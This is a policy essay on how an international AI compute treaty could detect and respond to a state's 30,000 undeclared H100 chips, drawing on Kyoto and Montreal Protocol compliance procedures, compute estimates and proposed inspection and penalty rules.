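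The state would explain the omission with documents such as the tenant's lease, delivery notes and lists of serial numbers. The foreign company that sold the chips could confirm them, much as Serbia's ozone office confirmed the date of a Bosnian export. If the documents matched, the committee would close the case without deciding whether the omission was an honest mistake. If they were insufficient, it would probably set a new date, as it did for Mali.

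However, the letter might never go out, because the Ozone Secretariat writes to states whose own figures exceed a limit, and a declaration of 100,000 chips might not exceed one. Another government would then have to complain, and it might have to reveal how it got the electricity data. The committee could not send anyone to count the chips unless the state invited it.

### What 30,000 chips could do in the meantime

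With the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, the missing chips could perform

30,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 1.19 × 10^19 FLOP a second

That is slightly more than 10^24 FLOP a day, and the total grows with every delay:

| Period | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto's time limit for corrections | 42 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Greece, from the question to the final decision | 108 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
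| A Montreal case that takes a year | 365 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

In the worst case, all 30,000 chips would work on one training run without interruption. They would then pass the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 operations in ten days. Training a leading model, at about 10^27 operations, would take them two years and eight months, so they could do 11 percent of that work during a case as long as Greece's and 37 percent in a year.

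Kyoto's procedure was slower than the table suggests, because the 108 days began only when the review report reached the committee. Greek officials had told the reviewers about the problem on 23 April 2007, 360 days before the suspension. In those 360 days, the chips could have done 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as in the Montreal case. Tajikistan's case under the Montreal Protocol took just over a year from its report to the finding. The two procedures therefore take almost the same time, although they differ greatly in what a state can lose.

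Neither procedure would be fast enough to interrupt a secret training run. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues therefore gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows twice as long for clarification. If the treaty's council then calls for an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours.

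Even if the council acted at once, six days would pass, in which the chips could do 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is six times the largest training run the draft permits, but less than one percent of the compute needed to train a leading model.

### Reasons to help first

The verification methods are new, so early alarms will often be wrong. Scher and Thiergart expect that most of the techniques they describe need years of research before anyone can use them. If each chip at the invented site needs 1.3 kilowatts, a treaty that suspended a state's rights based on power data would punish it for a correct declaration.

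Governments also differ in their ability to check reports. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may have no official who can check a chip inventory. Under the Montreal Protocol, money and outside consultants helped governments that lacked this kind of capacity produce their first data. The case for such help is much weaker for the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place and which can easily pay for their own inspectors.

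The best reason for leniency is that governments will find many errors before anyone else does. Suppose an official discovers the tenant's chips. If the state would lose the same rights by admitting the error as by being caught, it does better to stay silent, because it may never be caught. If it can correct the figure without penalty, it has little reason to stay silent and may come forward, as Belize did over its inflated baseline. Voluntary corrections are even more valuable where outsiders have trouble finding the truth, as they do with hidden chips.

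But allowing corrections without penalty would be riskier for AI chips than the Montreal record suggests. Zambia had counted the same refrigerant twice, so its correction removed gas that had never existed. A state that adds 30,000 chips to its declaration admits that real chips have been running without supervision. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a new chip register every 90 days, and in that time the missing chips could do 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which correcting the register would not undo. A dishonest government could also leave the chips out deliberately, wait for a letter and then claim it had only just learned of its tenant.

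### Reasons to penalise

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, too many for its small secretariat to investigate closely. AI chips are more concentrated, which Scher and Thiergart observe reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. A compute inspectorate could therefore examine each important declaration in depth, and would have less justification for waiting months for letters. But each of those governments could badly damage the treaty by leaving it.

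Damage from a false compute report may also be permanent. A treaty could reduce a state's future compute, much as Kyoto's penalty rule cut the next allowance of a state that exceeded its limit. But it could not take back a model the state had already trained and copied.

States would also have a stronger motive to hide chips than most governments had to misreport gases, so by the reasoning of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, penalties would have to be larger. A large penalty might deter a company that wants to save the cost of an inspection. It probably wouldn't deter a government that expects its secret model to give it a lasting military advantage, because no suspension of trade could outweigh that gain.

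Daley sees the same limit. He thinks two rivals will accept monitoring only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a government does expect this, fast detection matters more than a large penalty, because the training can then be stopped before the government benefits from it.

### What could the state lose?

Kyoto's enforcement branch could suspend the right to trade emission units because the treaty had created that right. No treaty has created an equivalent right for compute, so the drafters would need to find something that governments value and that others can withhold.

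One possibility is to suspend the right to buy chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body normally approves chip sales between members, and it could stop doing so. The ban on trading HCFCs with North Korea is a precedent. A ban on sales would hurt a country that imports its chips and wants more. It would do little in the short term to a country that already has the chips it needs, and even less to one that makes its own.

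Another is permission to train, since the same draft requires inspectors from the United States and China to approve every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Withholding approval comes closest to what Kyoto did, which was to let a state use a right only while others could trust its figures. It would stop the state's declared projects but not training on a hidden cluster, whose owner would never ask for approval.

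The draft also allows a much stronger measure. If the technical body cannot verify what chips are doing, their owner has to switch them off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would keep such pauses for extreme cases because of their cost. In one of their calculations they price an H100 at $2 an hour. On that basis, a pause for the disputed chips costs

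30,000 × $2 × 24 = $1.44 million a day

or about $10 million for a week and $156 million for 108 days. A week's pause would be a tolerable price for an honest mistake about a tenant, but 108 days would not. Short pauses therefore make sense only if inspectors can arrive quickly, and only if somebody knows where the chips are.

### Great powers and their secrets

None of the states that Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended was a great power, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the Montreal Protocol, China answered questions about CFC-11 without facing a formal case. Neither treaty therefore offers a precedent for taking a right away from a great power because of bad data.

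The record of arms control is not encouraging either. Under some treaties, a state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another state. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and report that states do not request these inspections when the suspect's patron is a great power. They propose that unusual compute data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

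The draft by Scher and colleagues would not solve this problem. Every member of its council must agree to a challenge inspection, and the first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under Kyoto, no state had such a veto over the enforcement branch, but reviewers still needed a state's consent to visit it.

If the invented state were one of these two powers, the most likely penalty would come from the other. That government could withdraw market access, which Daley lists as a possible response, or it could stop observing the limits itself. The second response resembles the ordinary right to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, a right Koskenniemi feared committees would weaken. It would also do the most harm if the 30,000 chips turned out to belong to a forgotten tenant. Great powers therefore have their own reason to want a quick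 and credible way to clear up mistakes.

Secrecy makes this harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. According to Daley, an inspector who checks chip inventories and network traffic could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. If the tenant in the invented case were an intelligence agency, the government could refuse to open the hall even though nothing forbidden was being trained there. Somalia's environment officials faced a milder version of this problem when an intelligence agency held the import records they needed.

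Refusal to share information about compute is thus weaker evidence of cheating than silence about refrigerants would be. But if a treaty accepted secrecy as an excuse, cheats could hide clusters wherever they could claim secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that, in nuclear inspections, others may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide, and that a treaty can make non-cooperation a violation in itself. This rule seems right for compute too, as long as inspectors ask only for what they need.

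Reviewers could first check the number of chips, which reveals little about the work done on them, and ask for logs only if the number is wrong. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests confidential hardware lists modelled on those that nuclear facilities send to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compares them with its inspectors' own measurements. Krawec considers the idea sound but hard to carry out soon, since no central body has the power to demand the lists. Baker and colleagues propose automated tests that would report only whether a state complies, with more detail released if an investigation required it.

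Such safeguards may still not be enough to secure an agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. As Daley recounts, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

### If the chips were somewhere else

The invented case is comparatively easy because the extra chips draw power at a declared site. In a separate building, they would draw about 30 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that utilities can see a steady load of 10 megawatts but cannot tell from its size whether it comes from AI chips, a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. They conclude that nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds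 that ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to use as hiding places than underwater data centers.

A few stations can measure the world's total emissions of a gas such as CFC-11, but hidden chips can't be measured this way. The nearest substitute is to compare production with known ownership. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

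The 30,000 missing chips are only 3 percent of that million-chip margin of error, whereas the unexplained emissions in the HFC-23 case were about ten times the margin of error. Comparing world totals would therefore not reveal a cluster of this size, and neither procedure could begin.

People who would know about an undeclared cluster are a better source. Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff among them. A treaty could encourage them to come forward by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Their evidence would also help to distinguish the two explanations at the declared site, since many people would know about an ordinary tenant and have no reason to keep quiet.

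### Combining the two approaches

Researchers have written much more about how to detect hidden compute than about how to respond once it is found. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to later work. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification. If doubts remain, inspectors focus on the suspicious site and then ask for more sensitive information. The strongest measures are pauses and partial penalties. This sequence starts like a Montreal case, but its final measures can be harsher than Kyoto's. The procedures under both treaties could help fill in its details.

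**Correction without penalty.** If the state reports the tenant before anyone asks, it should face no penalty. Once a letter has gone out, the state could have five days to correct the count on the same terms. Kyoto's six weeks would be too long. The waiver should cover only the wrong count. If the logs show a forbidden training run, the state should still be held responsible for the run. Otherwise, the rule would reward governments for waiting until someone noticed.

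The inspectorate should also keep a record of corrections, which did not count toward Kyoto's limits on errors, because a state could plausibly forget one tenant but not a new one every quarter. It should consider gaps at different sites together for the same reason. If a state left out 6,000 chips at each of five sites, each gap might fall within the error of the power data, even though the total would be 30,000. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter this kind of strategy, and Kyoto's 20 percent test, which added up errors from different years, had a similar purpose.

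**Cautious substitute figures.** Until the state explains the gap, the inspectorate could count 137,800 chips. The substitute figure would matter only if something depended on it. Under Kyoto, substitute figures protected buyers of units because the harm came from the accounts themselves. Recording a higher chip count, however, does not stop any chip from computing.

Substituting an estimate for missing logs would be more useful. For each day without records, the inspectorate could assume that the 30,000 chips had been training a model and count 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP against the state, or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 20 missing days. The state could remove this total by producing the logs. Otherwise, the inspectorate would treat those days as a possible undeclared run and look for the model. This gives an honest operator a reason to keep records, but it is harsh on one that really did lose them, so the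 inspectorate should accept other evidence, such as the tenant's bills.

**Separate treatment of system failures.** If a ministry leaves one tenant out of its declaration, it needs to correct the figure. If it keeps no list of tenants at any site, its next declaration will also be wrong, and it needs a plan to repair its reporting system. Kyoto's enforcement branch was right to treat this as a separate failure, but its suspensions lasted longer because it had to wait for reviewers. A compute treaty could limit the damage by letting a suspended state keep its rights at sites where inspectors have already counted the chips. Poorer governments should get help with keeping the list, as the Montreal Protocol's Article 5 parties do from the Multilateral Fund.

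The Montreal parties cautioned North Korea for years before they suspended its trade. In each month of reminders, the 30,000 chips could perform another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the state has not replied after five days, the demand for an inspection should follow automatically, without a vote. If the state keeps the inspectors out, suspension should follow in the same way. Because power data can mislead, the inspectorate should first look for a second, independent sign of extra chips, such as delivery records.

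Most of these steps have a precedent in some form, but none has one at the speed that compute requires:

| Step | Precedent | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power data lead to a letter | The Ozone Secretariat queries reported figures above a limit | An outside measurement is enough to start a case |
| The state can correct the count without penalty | Kyoto allowed six weeks | Five days are enough, and a forbidden run remains punishable |
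| Inspectors count the chips | Kyoto's reviewers visited with the state's consent | Access within 24 hours, so far only in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| A higher figure replaces the declared one | Kyoto's adjustments | Unrecorded chip time counts as training |
| The state repairs a failed register | Greece and four other states did so under suspension | Sites that inspectors have counted keep their rights |
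| Silence leads to suspension | Kyoto treated silence as acceptance of an adjustment; the Montreal parties voted to suspend North Korea's trade | Suspension follows automatically within days |

The last step, automatic suspension, is the least certain. It would immediately affect a small country that imports its chips, but the United States or China could ignore it unless the other was willing to act, and an automatic rule cannot make either country willing. The rule can at least define refusal in advance, so that the two governments do not have to argue about the rule while the chips are running.
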